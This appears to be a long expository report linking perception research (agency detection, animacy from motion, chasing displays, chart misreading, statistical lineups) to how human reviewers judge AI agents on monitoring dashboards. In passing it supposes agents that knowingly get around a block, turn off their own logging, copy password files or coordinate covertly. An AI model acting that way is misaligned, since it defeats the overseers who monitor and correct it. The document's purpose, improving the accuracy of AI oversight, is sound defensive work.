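If false detections encourage belief in ghosts and spirits, believers should make more of them than other people. Van Elk (2013), in *Paranormal believers are more prone to illusory agency detection than skeptics*, found this difference with point-light walkers, which are human figures shown only as moving dots. Believers had a lower d′, a measure of how well they could tell whether a walker was present, because they more often said yes when there was none. But the difference disappeared in the films with the most distracting dots, where an overactive detector should cause the most errors. The difference was also unrelated to traditional religious belief.

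In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) looked for the same link in a much larger sample. They asked 723 people to find either faces or houses in noisy grey images. In the first block, half of the images contained one. In the second block, either a quarter or three quarters did, and the researchers told participants which.

Average d′ was 1.57 and average c was −0.02, so there was almost no response bias in either direction. People looking for faces had a false-alarm rate of 17%, compared with 25% for people looking for houses. A detector tuned to agents should produce more false alarms for faces than for houses. The comparison isn't perfect, since the houses were more varied than the faces and the two sets contained different amounts of noise. The researchers also excluded two images of pure noise that an unusual number of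 people had called faces. They could see face-like features that had formed in these images by chance, so some false alarms are due more to the image than to the viewer.

People who believed more strongly in the paranormal made slightly more false alarms. A person one standard deviation above the average in belief had about 10% higher odds of a false alarm, enough to raise a rate of 22% to about 24%. False alarms rose more with the proportion of images that showed real faces or houses, from 15% when it was a quarter to 26% when it was three quarters.

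Participants were right to shift in this direction, but they should have shifted further. If both errors are equally bad, the best c for someone with a d′ of 1.57 is about 0.7 when a quarter of the images are real and −0.7 when three quarters are. Participants averaged 0.15 and −0.13, roughly a fifth of those values.

### Expectation in place of a fixed bias

Andersen's alternative to Barrett's device starts from the importance of such expectations. It belongs to a family of theories called predictive processing, or predictive coding, in which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory input. The brain judges each guess by how well it explains the input and by how likely it seemed beforehand:

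P(agent | input) ∝ P(input | agent) × P(agent)

Suppose one viewer expects 75% of films to contain a walker and another expects 25%. They watch a fairly clear film that is 20 times more typical of scrambled dots than of a walker. The first viewer should put the chance of a walker at 13% and the second at just under 2%, so both say no. If noise makes the film only 1.5 times more typical of scrambled dots, the first viewer's estimate rises to 67% and the second's to 18%. They now give opposite answers to the same film, because their estimates depend more on their expectations when the film is less reliable.

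A fixed bias would push both viewers towards answering yes. On Andersen's account, expectations can push people either way, so people who expect few agents should miss real ones. The account also applies to things other than agents. In Andersen's example, someone whose shoe bumps into something at night will probably experience it as a snake if they are in a snake pit, and as a stone if they are in a quarry.

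*Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Andersen and colleagues put people in a virtual forest with no agents in it. The researchers told some people that they had a 95% chance of meeting at least one being, and told others that the chance was 5%. People reported more beings when they had been told the higher chance, and also when there was mist. Because the forest was empty, the experiment couldn't show whether low expectations make people miss beings that are there.

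In Szymanek and Homan's experiment, blindfolded participants listened to 120 five-second recordings of forest sounds and said whether each contained a human voice speaking a made-up word. Half of the recordings did. The researchers told one group that the chance of a voice was 75% and the other that it was 25%, and they added white noise to half of the recordings. They analysed the answers of 104 people, after removing, among others, 12 who had guessed the purpose early on. The rates below come from the average number of each kind of response, and d′ and c are approximate because they are calculated from those rates.

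| Recordings | Group expected voices in | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 75% | 94% | 13% | 2.7 | −0.22 |
| No added noise | 25% | 93% | 7% | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| White noise | 75% | 74% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| White noise | 25% | 61% | 8% | 1.7 | 0.56 |

When listening to white noise, people who expected many voices made more than twice as many false alarms as people who expected few, but they missed fewer of the real voices (26% versus 39%). Expectation changed the response criterion (c), but the researchers found no evidence that it changed sensitivity (d′).

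The researchers predicted that noise would make the group with high expectations even readier to hear voices, but it had no significant effect of that kind. By the raw counts, this group said yes to 54% of the recordings without noise and 47% of those with it. Even people who believed that three quarters of the recordings contained a voice leaned slightly towards "no" when they couldn't hear properly. This result is a problem for Barrett's hypothesis, and it isn't quite what one would expect from Andersen's account either.

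Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, repeated the experiment with point-light walkers. The 74 participants each judged whether 160 films contained a walker. Half did, but participants were told beforehand that either 75% or 25% would. Again, the group told 75% was more inclined to say yes. The gap was largest at the highest of four noise levels, where the criterion c differed by about 0.53 between the groups. But noise made both groups more inclined to say no, which the researchers conclude "seems to strongly speak against the HADD model".

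The people with high expectations may have reported more walkers because they guessed more shrewdly, not because they saw more. Someone who can't make anything out but believes that three quarters of the films contain a walker does best by saying yes. Witt and colleagues' simulations showed that researchers can't use c to tell a change in perception from a change in how people decide. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol acknowledge that participants may have fallen back on the stated percentage at the highest noise level, and suggest adding a group that knows the true figure. The experiments therefore give stronger support to Andersen's prediction about what people will answer than to the claim about what they perceive.

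Believing the stated figure also seems to matter. The 26 participants who worked out the purpose of the walker experiment by the halfway point showed almost no effect of expectation. Among the others, c differed by about 0.5 between the two groups. In both experiments, the practice trials matched the false percentages, so participants had seen or heard a little evidence for what they had been told.

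### The case against the device, and for it

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, think researchers should abandon the idea of an overactive agency detector. They argue that almost 30 years of research have produced no evidence for it, and that people are reluctant to report agents when the cues are ambiguous. They discount a famous animation whose shapes people describe as jealous or angry, because its makers designed the shapes to move like agents. Believers may detect more agents because they already believe in them.

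They also question whether detecting agents would explain much even if people did it too readily. People can quickly see something as an agent from simple cues, but working out what it believes or wants takes effort. Someone who mistakes a rustle for a predator should run, and doesn't need to wonder what the predator is thinking. Many gods also have no body that someone could think they saw in the bushes.

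Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people explain events by appealing to minds when they badly want an explanation and have no simpler one. Their example comes from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Azande of central Africa. A granary had collapsed on some people, and the Azande knew that termites had weakened it. They still blamed witchcraft, because termites didn't explain why it fell at that moment on those people. Willard and Russell-Wilks expect such explanations to become less common when other accepted ones are available, as happened with rainmaking rituals in China. The theory is plausible, but their paper is a review and reports no experiment that tests it against rival theories.

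"No supportive evidence" is also an overstatement. Van Elk's 2013 result offers partial support. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen mention two earlier sets of studies, by Nieuwboer and colleagues in 2015 and van Elk in 2021, that found more agency detection under threat, although in those studies too the threat was unrelated to the task. Maij and colleagues cite an experiment in which threatening pictures led anxious people to hear speech that wasn't there.

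Atkinson's 2024 review, as summarised by Willard and Russell-Wilks, is the most direct recent defence of the hypothesis. Atkinson argues that critics have confused using the hypothesis to explain where religious belief first came from with using it to explain how existing beliefs persist. Evidence against the second use does not necessarily count against the first, and in Atkinson's view the principle of error management can rescue both. Willard and Russell-Wilks reply that researchers already understand the difference, and that both uses require a bias towards detecting agents that experiments have failed to find. Their argument is stronger, because error management can explain why such a bias would have been useful but can't show that it exists.

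A better defence is that the experiments may be unable to detect the bias. A student who misses a walker on a screen comes to no harm, so the unequal harms that are supposed to have produced the bias are absent. Willard and Russell-Wilks themselves cite research showing that people correct the illusion of a face in an object within about a quarter of a second, while Maij and colleagues gave participants up to ten seconds to respond after each film. A detector could fire too often, and people could correct its false alarms before they pressed a button. Barrett has accepted that people usually dismiss such false alarms. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen add that a detector might always be oversensitive, in which case extra threat would make no difference, and that people could have learned the bias from living among other people.

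This version of the hypothesis is hard to refute, but it predicts much less. It describes a momentary reaction, and a person who reads a transcript for ten minutes has plenty of time to overrule that reaction.

### What might apply to people who review AI agents

Participants in the walker experiments had to decide whether a walker was in the film, whereas AI reviewers already know that a system acted and have to decide what the action was for. Detecting a walker doesn't show that its behaviour serves a goal, let alone that it intends a particular act. Barrett's theory also treats detecting an agent and attributing beliefs and desires to it as separate steps. So there is no reason to expect reviewers to have the false-alarm rates measured in these experiments, and no good basis for teaching them that evolution has made them see agents everywhere. The clips of moving shapes come closest to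 the reviewers' question, but results from 37 people judging six seconds of animation are a poor guide to how someone would judge a written record with time to check it.

The findings on expectation are a better source of hypotheses. In the earlier example, the phrase "get around this" raised the probability of a knowing evasion from 2% to 11%. A reviewer who believes that 20% of flagged retries are knowing evasions, and gives the phrase exactly the right weight, will arrive at 60%. This reviewer appears to read malice into the phrase only because they have the wrong base rate, and the remedy is to give them the right one.

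A company could check this by giving two groups of reviewers the same transcripts with different stated base rates. If Andersen's account applies, the groups should disagree most over cases with little evidence, such as short summaries, and least over full transcripts that settle the matter. Reviewers would benefit from knowing the real base rate, though Müller and Hartmann's participants adjusted far too little even when they knew it. If the stated rate is misleadingly low, reviewers may start to miss agents that did mean to break a rule, much as the people who expected few voices missed more of the real ones.

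Willard and Russell-Wilks's theory suggests a different experiment. Reviewers often have to explain why something odd happened, and a motive may be the easiest explanation when the record contains no technical cause. If so, telling them about a known fault, such as a misleading error message, should make them less likely to infer intent. But like the Azande with their termites, a reviewer might accept that the message was misleading and still want to know why the agent chose that particular way around the block. The experiment would also have to include agents that met the same fault and knowingly broke the rule, because a technical explanation that made reviewers drop every suspicion would prevent false alarms but also cause them to miss deliberate violations.

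## Shapes and movements that make data look purposeful

Even if people have no general tendency to see agents, some displays still fool them. A few simple movements resemble those of living things so closely that a display with no agent behind it can look as if it has one. In signal detection theory terms, such movements make innocent cases look more suspicious, so even a viewer with a sensible criterion will raise more false alarms.

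The classic demonstration is a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described just the shapes and their movements. Almost all the others told a story about people, typically with the large triangle as a bully and the two smaller shapes trying to get away from it.

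Willard and Russell-Wilks discount this animation as evidence of an overactive detector. Their objection doesn't matter much to display designers, who need to know which movements make shapes look purposeful. The film combines too many movements to show which ones have this effect, so later researchers studied them separately.

### One mark on its own

In *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000), Tremoulet and Feldman showed people one small shape that changed speed and direction partway across an empty screen. The more it sped up and the more sharply it turned, the more alive it looked. An oblong looked more alive if it rotated to line up with its new direction, as an animal does.

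These changes suggest life because nothing else on the screen explains them. In *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006), the screen also contained paddles that the shape could hit. People rated the shape as less alive when a collision seemed to have caused its motion, but other surroundings made it look more alive.

Ratings of intention in that study tracked ratings of life, and the paper concludes that seeing something as alive may require crediting it with a minimal mind. The evidence for this is thin, since one vague impression could produce both ratings. Under either explanation, a display that makes a mark look lively may also make its behaviour look intended, without giving someone judging an AI agent any new evidence about what the agent understood.

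### How direct a chase has to be

When two marks move, one can appear to chase the other. Gao, Newman and Scholl measured this in *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009). Several discs moved around a screen, and in some displays one of them, the "wolf", chased another, the "sheep". Viewers had to find the chase. The researchers varied the chasing subtlety, the largest angle by which the wolf could stray from a direct line to the sheep. At 0 degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep. At 30 degrees, it could head anywhere within a 60-degree window centred on the sheep.

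Viewers found the chase readily when the wolf strayed by up to about 30 degrees, but did much worse at 60. Yet a wolf at 60 degrees is still an effective hunter. If it chooses evenly among the directions open to it, and the sheep is some way off, the average share of its movement that closes the gap is

sin θ / θ

where θ is the chasing subtlety in radians. That comes to 95% at 30 degrees, 83% at 60 and 64% at 90. Going from 30 to 60 degrees therefore takes away about an eighth of the wolf's progress, but most of the viewer's ability to see what it is doing.

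In another task, participants steered the sheep and tried not to get caught. They escaped easily from a wolf that came straight at them, because they could see it coming, and from one that strayed so far that it hardly chased at all. They did worst against wolves that strayed a moderate amount. Chases were also easier to find when the shapes were darts that pointed the way they were going, and harder when the darts pointed elsewhere.

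Even a direct chase takes some effort to find. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each extra object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as the search for objects of identical colour. The paper concludes that chasing doesn't pop out of a display, and that viewers have to work through subsets of the objects. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) instead models a first stage that searches the whole display at once for goal-directed movement, followed by a selective stage that works out intent. The two accounts are compatible if the first stage only produces candidates and the second has to check them. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task*, from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the mechanisms as still poorly understood.

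People can also sense a chase without knowing who is chasing. In the experiments in *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, viewers tried to pick out either the wolf (the chaser) or the sheep (its target). They were better at spotting the sheep, even though a predator might seem more urgent to notice.

### Who sees chases that aren't there

In *Seeing minds*, Lisøy, Biegler and colleagues (2022) tested the theory that people with psychosis read too much mind into what they see, and that autistic people read too little. In the study, 300 members of the public and 26 patients with psychosis watched five-second displays of dots that seemed to move at random, and said whether one dot was chasing another. The researchers counted reporting a chase that wasn't there as reading in too much, and missing a real one as reading in too little.

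Members of the public who had more psychotic-like experiences, such as mild paranoia, were more inclined to see chases that weren't there. Those with more autistic traits weren't biased either way but were worse at telling chases from other movement. Many people had both kinds of trait, so the researchers also analysed the two together. In that analysis, everyone leaned towards missing chases except people high in both. The patients did about as well as a matched comparison group and showed no sign of reading too much into the movement, although 26 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

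The general bias towards "no chase" matches what Maij and colleagues found with point-light walkers. But studies keep finding individual differences. PsyPost's *Paranoia and teleological thinking tied to social hallucinations in vision* reports a similar link for paranoia and a tendency to see purpose in events, and *Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) links the perception of animacy from motion to spiritual experiences. A company that shows its staff animated displays should therefore expect some of them to see many more pursuits than others, even if the average reviewer sees too few.

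### Darts that seem to hunt

*The Wolfpack Effect* (Gao, McCarthy and Scholl, 2010) showed that shapes can seem to hunt a target without pursuing it. Darts moved around at random, but each kept turning to point at one moving disc. They looked like a pack stalking the disc, even though their direction of travel was unrelated to it. When the darts instead stayed at right angles to the disc, they turned in step with it just as precisely but looked indifferent to it.

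The illusion changed what people did. They were worse at detecting a real chase when the other darts in the display pointed at the disc than when those darts were at right angles to it. Participants steering a disc through a field of darts tended to avoid areas where the darts faced the disc. So a misleading cue can produce a false alarm and a miss at the same time, as the viewer watches the harmless darts and overlooks the shape that is really chasing.

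Telling people that a shape is irrelevant may not stop it from affecting them. Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016), in *Animacy & Action*, had participants collect "food" dots with a cursor while several darts sat on the screen. The darts were irrelevant to the task, but participants did worse when the darts turned to face the cursor.

People also seem to remember these scenes better. In a matching game described in *Animacy & Memory*, participants matched pairs of wolfpack animations more efficiently than pairs in which the darts pointed directly away from the disc. The advantage also appeared when discs with eyes replaced the darts. If the same is true of replays of AI agents, a reviewer looking back over a week's work would remember more of the runs that looked like a hunt and might overestimate how common they were. This is a guess, because remembering where a picture was in a game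 is very different from estimating how often something happens.

### Prices that climb and prices that fall

People often describe a line on a chart as though it moved. Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, studied two kinds of these metaphors in stock market commentary. Agent metaphors describe a price movement as a deliberate action ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), while object metaphors describe it as something that happens to a thing ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff").

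The researchers collected 1,454 descriptions of three stock indices from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000, and another 774 from the following winter. The share of agent metaphors rose with the size of an index's gain that day, and the share of object metaphors rose with the size of its loss. In the first sample, the day's gain had a correlation of 0.27 with the share of agent metaphors and −0.33 with the share of object metaphors, so it explained only about a tenth of the variation in wording. The contrast tended to be sharper on days when the price moved steadily, though one of the four tests of this was not statistically significant. In the second sample, the most common verbs were "jumped" and "climbed" for a steady rise, and "fell" and "tumbled" for a steady fall.

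To test whether commentators use more agent language for rising prices because they like them, Morris and colleagues had Stanford students describe charts aloud. Some students believed that a rise meant more local jobs, and others that it meant worse energy shortages and blackouts. Both groups used more agent language for rises than for falls, with average ratings of 2.71 and 1.49, and whether a rise was good news made no difference. The researchers acknowledge that English may simply have more agent phrases for going up, which could also explain the pattern.

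Another experiment tested whether the wording affects forecasts. Students at Cornell saw six days of prices, either as a graph or a table, with a commentator's description of each day. They then predicted the next day's close on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The figures below are the average prediction after a rise minus the average after a fall, so a higher number means a stronger belief that the trend would continue.

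| Commentator's wording | Prices shown as a graph | Prices shown as a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphor | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Day-to-day market movements are close to a random walk, in which today's rise doesn't help predict tomorrow's movement, so the best answer is zero in every case. With a graph, agent language raised belief that the trend would continue by about one point. With a table, the increase was about 0.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

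Morris and colleagues conclude that the words made readers see the line as an action, and that a graph helped because it looks like a path. Readers may instead have taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator thought the rise was real. The researchers reject this explanation because it can't account for why the graph mattered. But the difference between graph and table was significant only when participants predicted what the programme's audience would guess, not when they made their own forecasts. The effect on their own forecasts also disappeared once the analysis controlled for what they thought the commentator expected. The second explanation therefore remains plausible. Under either explanation, the choice of verb changed what people expected to happen next. The paper gives the number of participants as 64, but its statistical tests imply about 108.

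### Predictions for AI dashboards

Recent papers have applied this research to AI, mainly to chatbots. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, mention the illusory chases and the overactive agency detector as reasons people might see a mind in a chatbot. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, cite Heider and Simmel to argue that AI is an especially noticeable case of a general habit. The main cue in both papers is fluent language, which comes from the model, whereas many of the cues on a dashboard come from whoever designed the display.

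The experiments suggest some specific predictions, but these are untested in that none of the studies described here used an AI monitoring display.

| Display | Cue | Prediction | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node diagram in which agents glide between systems | Self-started motion, changes of speed and direction | Reviewers judge an agent more purposeful than when they read the same events in a list | Single moving shapes |
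| One agent's node trailing another's | Pursuit | Reviewers report a chase, and identify the target more reliably than the pursuer | Wolf and sheep discs |
| Arrows that keep pointing at a sensitive system | Facing | Unrelated agents seem to converge on the system, and reviewers overlook one that really is approaching it | Wolfpack darts |
| Named icons with eyes | Facing, agent language | Reviewers write "Scout went looking for the key" when the log shows only that a process opened a file | Discs with eyes, stock commentary |
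| Replay of an agent's path with minor steps removed | Direct pursuit | A wandering run looks like a straight dash for its last target | Chasing subtlety |
| Rising line of resource use, captioned "climbing" | Upward movement, agent language | Reviewers expect the rise to continue | Stock charts |
| Falling line of log entries | Downward movement | Reviewers describe a breakdown, and miss an agent that turned off its own logging | Stock charts |

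The last prediction deserves the most attention because it concerns missed intent. If people describe falling lines the way they describe falling objects, they may treat a drop in logging as a fault when it could be deliberate. The prediction about resource use is less certain. Unlike share prices, an agent's resource use may well keep rising once it starts to rise, in which case reviewers who expect this would be right. A company would have to check its own records before calling that expectation a bias.

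Animation software can add cues that aren't in the data. A log might record that an agent opened one file at 10:02 and another at 10:05. To show this as movement, the software has to add a path between them, and many animation tools make objects speed up and slow down along the way so that the motion looks natural. Such changes in speed made Tremoulet and Feldman's shapes look alive. The position of each file on the screen is often arbitrary too, so an agent may seem to head straight for the password file only because of where the designer put that file. A simple check is to shuffle the positions and replay the run. If the agent no longer seems to head for anything, the layout created the impression.

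Removing minor steps from a replay has a similar effect. Suppose an agent opens 40 files during a job, and the replay shows only the five that a monitor marked as sensitive. The replay then omits the detours that would have made the path look aimless, and the remaining path may be direct enough that viewers see the agent as chasing something.

The paddle experiments suggest showing what set off each movement, though this remedy is also untested. If a user's request or a scheduled job appears on the screen just before the agent moves, the movement should look less spontaneous. But the display should show only causes that the log records, because attaching the nearest plausible trigger to every action would make an agent acting on its own look as though it were responding to one.

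Lines between nodes may also weaken the impression of a chase. Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, showed viewers a "wolf" disc chasing a "sheep" disc among other moving discs, with lines joining two pairs of discs. Viewers could find the chase when the lines joined only bystanders, but became much worse at it when one line joined the wolf to a bystander and the other joined the sheep to a different bystander. Most node diagrams are full of such lines, so viewers might see fewer imaginary chases in them than the table suggests, and miss more real ones.

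### Using the same cues to find real pursuit

Sometimes one agent really does follow another, for example by opening every file the other has just changed, usually within a minute. That pattern is easy to miss in a log of several thousand lines, but it might be obvious in seconds if each agent is a dot on a map of the files. Arrows could also help, provided that each one stands for a recorded event, such as a request sent to a particular system. Ten agents that have all queried the same database within a minute may be coordinating, and arrows converging on the database would draw attention to that possibility.

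The pattern would support the second of the four claims, that the behaviour served a goal, but not the third or fourth, because an agent assigned to check another agent's work would trail that agent in the same way.

A company also shouldn't rely on people to spot such patterns on a crowded screen, because the search is slow and people easily miss a roundabout pursuit. Software can first calculate how often one agent's actions follow another's and how often that would happen by chance, then replay the few unusual pairs with little else on the screen. The calculation doesn't depend on a straight path, so it can also detect an agent that takes detours.

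A company could test whether such a display helps by borrowing a control from the chasing experiments, in which the wolf heads for the sheep's mirrored position on the screen instead of the sheep. The wolf moves just as purposefully but is not chasing anything visible. One group of reviewers would judge a mixture of real and mirrored replays, and a second group would judge the same runs from a list of events. The company would compare the groups on d′, because replays that only lowered c would not make reviewers any better at recognising pursuit.

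## Seeing patterns in charts of random data

Reviewers also read static charts, and they can make mistakes there before they think about purpose. Someone might notice a spike in an agent's network requests and ask what the agent was trying to do. In asking, the reviewer assumes the first of the four claims, that something unusual happened, when the spike may be due to chance. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues call this mistake apophenia, which means seeing patterns in random noise.

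### Forty panels on an ordinary day

Suppose a dashboard has 40 panels, each tracking one measure such as failed logins or deleted files. Each panel has a 5% chance of looking unusual on a day when nothing is wrong. If the panels are independent, then:

expected false alarms = 40 × 0.05 = 2

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Someone who checks this dashboard every morning will see something strange on most days, even if the agents always behave normally. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Filters and time windows make it worse, because every new setting produces another set of charts. Viewing the 40 panels by hour, day and week gives 120 charts and an average of six false alarms. The reviewer's notes will probably mention the false alarms but not the charts that looked normal.

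Real panels tend to move together. The average is still two false alarms a day, but they cluster, so many days have none and a few have ten. When a busy day at the company makes ten panels spike at once, it can look like a coordinated attack.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of panels. This stricter criterion also misses more real events. The table assumes a d′ of 2 for each panel.

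| Rule for reporting a panel | False alarms per day | Chance of at least one | Real events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual at the 5% level | 2 | 87% | 64% |
| Unusual at the 0.125% level (5% ÷ 40) | 0.05 | 5% | 15% |
| Unusual at the 5% level on two days running | 0.1 | 10% | 41% |

Waiting for a second day works fairly well because it uses more data, but only if the event lasts that long and the two days are independent. If an agent deliberately copies a password file once, the copying won't show up on the second day.

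The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's. It sorts the panels by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce something at least as extreme, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the next with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on, then reports every panel up to the last one that meets its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 and the rest are large, it reports all four panels, while Bonferroni's rule would report only the first. The procedure aims to keep the false share of reports to about 5% on average, which is closer to what a reviewer with limited time needs.

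*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report chance patterns when they explore data freely. The researchers gave 28 people artificial data on shopping and sleep, with a few real relationships planted in it, and asked them to note down what they found. More than 60% of the findings were false.

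According to lecture slides on the experiment by Garg and Wang (2022), participants reported an average of between five and six findings each and made another 22 comparisons that they didn't report. The sleep data had ten attributes, which makes 45 possible pairs, and only five pairs were truly related. Someone who picked pairs at random would have been wrong 89% of the time, so the participants, who were wrong 60% of the time, did better than chance. The comparison is rough because they could also report differences in averages or shapes. Much of their error rate therefore comes from how few of the pairs were truly related.

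The researchers also tried three ways of filtering out false findings. An ordinary statistical test on the same data reduced the share of findings that were false to 11%. Testing on fresh data reduced it to 4.6%, and testing on the old data with a correction for every comparison, reported or not, reduced it to 6%. A company whose agents run all day can easily get fresh data by waiting a week. For one-off events it would need the correction instead, which means recording every chart its reviewers looked at.

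### The lineup

A lineup tests whether a pattern in a chart stands out from what chance would produce. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) modelled it on the police procedure in which a witness has to pick a suspect out of a row of people. For example, a lineup could test an apparent burst at 3 a.m. in a chart of one agent's failed network requests.

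1. The company states what "nothing going on" would mean. Here it might be that requests fail at random times of day.
2. Software creates 19 artificial datasets on that assumption, by giving the same number of failures random times, and draws each one in the same style as the real chart.
3. The software puts the real chart in a random position among the 19 decoys.
4. A viewer who has never seen the real chart picks the one that looks most different, and ideally explains why.
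5. If the viewer picks the real chart, the p-value is 1/20, because luck alone would lead to that choice 5% of the time.

Nobody has to decide in advance what kind of pattern counts. The 5% applies whether the viewer responds to a burst, a gap or a steady rhythm, but it doesn't apply to a statistical test that someone designs after noticing the burst.

Buja and colleagues also describe a warm-up called the Rorschach, after the inkblot test. The viewer looks through charts of random data, without knowing whether the real chart is among them, and reports anything that seems meaningful. The viewer's false-alarm rate is the share of random charts in which they report something. Before using a new dashboard, reviewers could do this to learn which kinds of accidental pattern tend to fool them.

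More viewers can make the result stronger. If five people look at the lineup and three pick the real chart, the probability of at least that many doing so by luck is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%, provided that their choices are independent. They aren't, because everyone sees the same 20 charts. Suppose the real chart is pure chance. There is still a 1-in-20 chance that it happens to be the strangest of the 20, and if the five viewers have the same idea of strange, they will all pick it. Five out of five would then be no more convincing than one out of one. Real viewers agree only some of the time, so the right figure for three out of five is above 0.1% and could be several per cent. New decoys for each viewer would help, though they would all still be looking at the same real chart.

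An example in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) shows how much a p-value can change when viewers share a lineup. The researchers drew the 2012 US presidential election result as two towers of states and hid it among 19 results simulated from the final polls. Of 72 viewers, 12 picked the real result, while three or four would be expected to by chance. If their choices had been independent, the p-value would be about 0.0002. But they all saw the same lineup, and adjusting for this raises the p-value to 0.0077, more than 30 times as high.

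Five out of six viewers in that example missed a chart that the group as a whole identified. So one reviewer's failure to pick out the real chart is weak evidence that nothing happened. It is even weaker evidence about intent, since a single deliberate act may not change the shape of a chart.

In an earlier validation study, in 2013, the same three researchers compared lineups with conventional tests. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports that the viewers detected a real effect about as well as a standard test in simple cases, and much better when contaminated data broke the test's assumptions. Li and colleagues advise against using a lineup where an adequate numerical test exists, because a lineup takes more work. Majumder and colleagues later analyzed ten online experiments and found that viewers' skill varied a lot, and that practice made people faster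 but no more accurate.

Failed requests often come in bursts for ordinary reasons, such as an agent retrying the same download five times. If the software scatters every failure at random, the decoys will look smooth, and viewers will easily pick the real chart because of the retries. Moving each group of retries as a unit would make the comparison fairer, because viewers would then be judging whether the agent's jobs bunch at 3 a.m., which is what the company wants to know.

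A lineup can also go wrong if a reviewer tests only the panel that caught their eye. Suppose the reviewer picks the strangest of 40 random panels and hides it among 19 ordinary decoys. The strangest of all 59 panels (the original 40 plus the 19 decoys) is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a 40-in-59 chance that it came from the dashboard. A viewer who always picks the most extreme chart will therefore pick the reviewer's panel 68% of the time, instead of the 5% expected in a fair lineup of 20. To make the test fair, each decoy should be the strangest panel from its own simulated dashboard of 40. The reviewer could instead test the same panel with the following week's data, if the pattern is likely to last.

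Lineups can consist of transcripts as well as charts, although realistic decoys are harder to make.

### Stating a belief before seeing the data

As a quicker precaution than a lineup, reviewers can record what they expect before they see a chart. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023) tested this with 80 people in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*. Each person judged 16 scatterplots on everyday topics, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have less free time. Half of the topics had no true relationship. Most plots had only nine points, and six of the 16 gave a misleading picture.

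Half of the participants drew the trend they expected before seeing the data. They then described the true relationship correctly 54% of the time, compared with 44.5% for people who went straight to the data. Their false discovery rate, the share of claimed relationships that didn't exist, was 47.2%, compared with 53.5% for the other group.

The set-up also favoured prior beliefs. The researchers had based the true relationships on what 40 other people expected, so common sense was usually right. Reviewers' expectations about AI agents may be much less accurate, and someone who starts by writing "probably sabotage" might then stick to it. In the experiment, people who had stated a belief were less willing to trust the plots with 40 points, which were always accurate, and one decided that such a sample must be "wrong in some sense". This is only weak evidence that people stick to beliefs they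 have stated, because each person saw only two of these plots.

*Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) compared people's judgements with those of statistical models. Participants said what correlation they expected between two variables, saw 7, 15 or 30 data points, and gave a new estimate. One model started from the participant's stated belief and updated it by the rules of probability, while another started with no prior belief. The models were generally more accurate, but people did better than both when the data happened to be extreme and so badly misrepresented the true correlation. People seemed to discount data that looked implausible. They were also too confident, and their estimates varied more than the models'.

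Here too, the average beliefs of 61 other people determined what counted as true. A reviewer who discounts a strange chart because agents "don't do that" will often be right, but will miss the first case of a new kind of behaviour. One compromise is to have reviewers write down, before opening the chart, what they expect and what would change their mind, though nobody has tested this in AI monitoring.

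### Displays that show uncertainty

Suppose a monitor has flagged 10 of an agent's 100 runs. The chart shows a rate of 10%, but with so few runs the 95% range is roughly 4% to 16%. An error bar shows that range as a line. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one plausible value of the rate, so the rate jumps around more when it is more uncertain. A quantile dotplot shows the possible values as, say, 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance, and the reader can count how many lie above a threshold.

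*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) compared animated plots with error bars. People who saw the animations judged more accurately how reliably one quantity would exceed another. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2018), people decided when to catch a bus. With 50-dot plots, their decisions earned 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than with no information on uncertainty. The two tasks were too different to show whether dots or animations are better, and neither involved deciding whether a pattern was real. Animation has a particular drawback for AI monitoring, because a mark that starts moving on its own can look alive.

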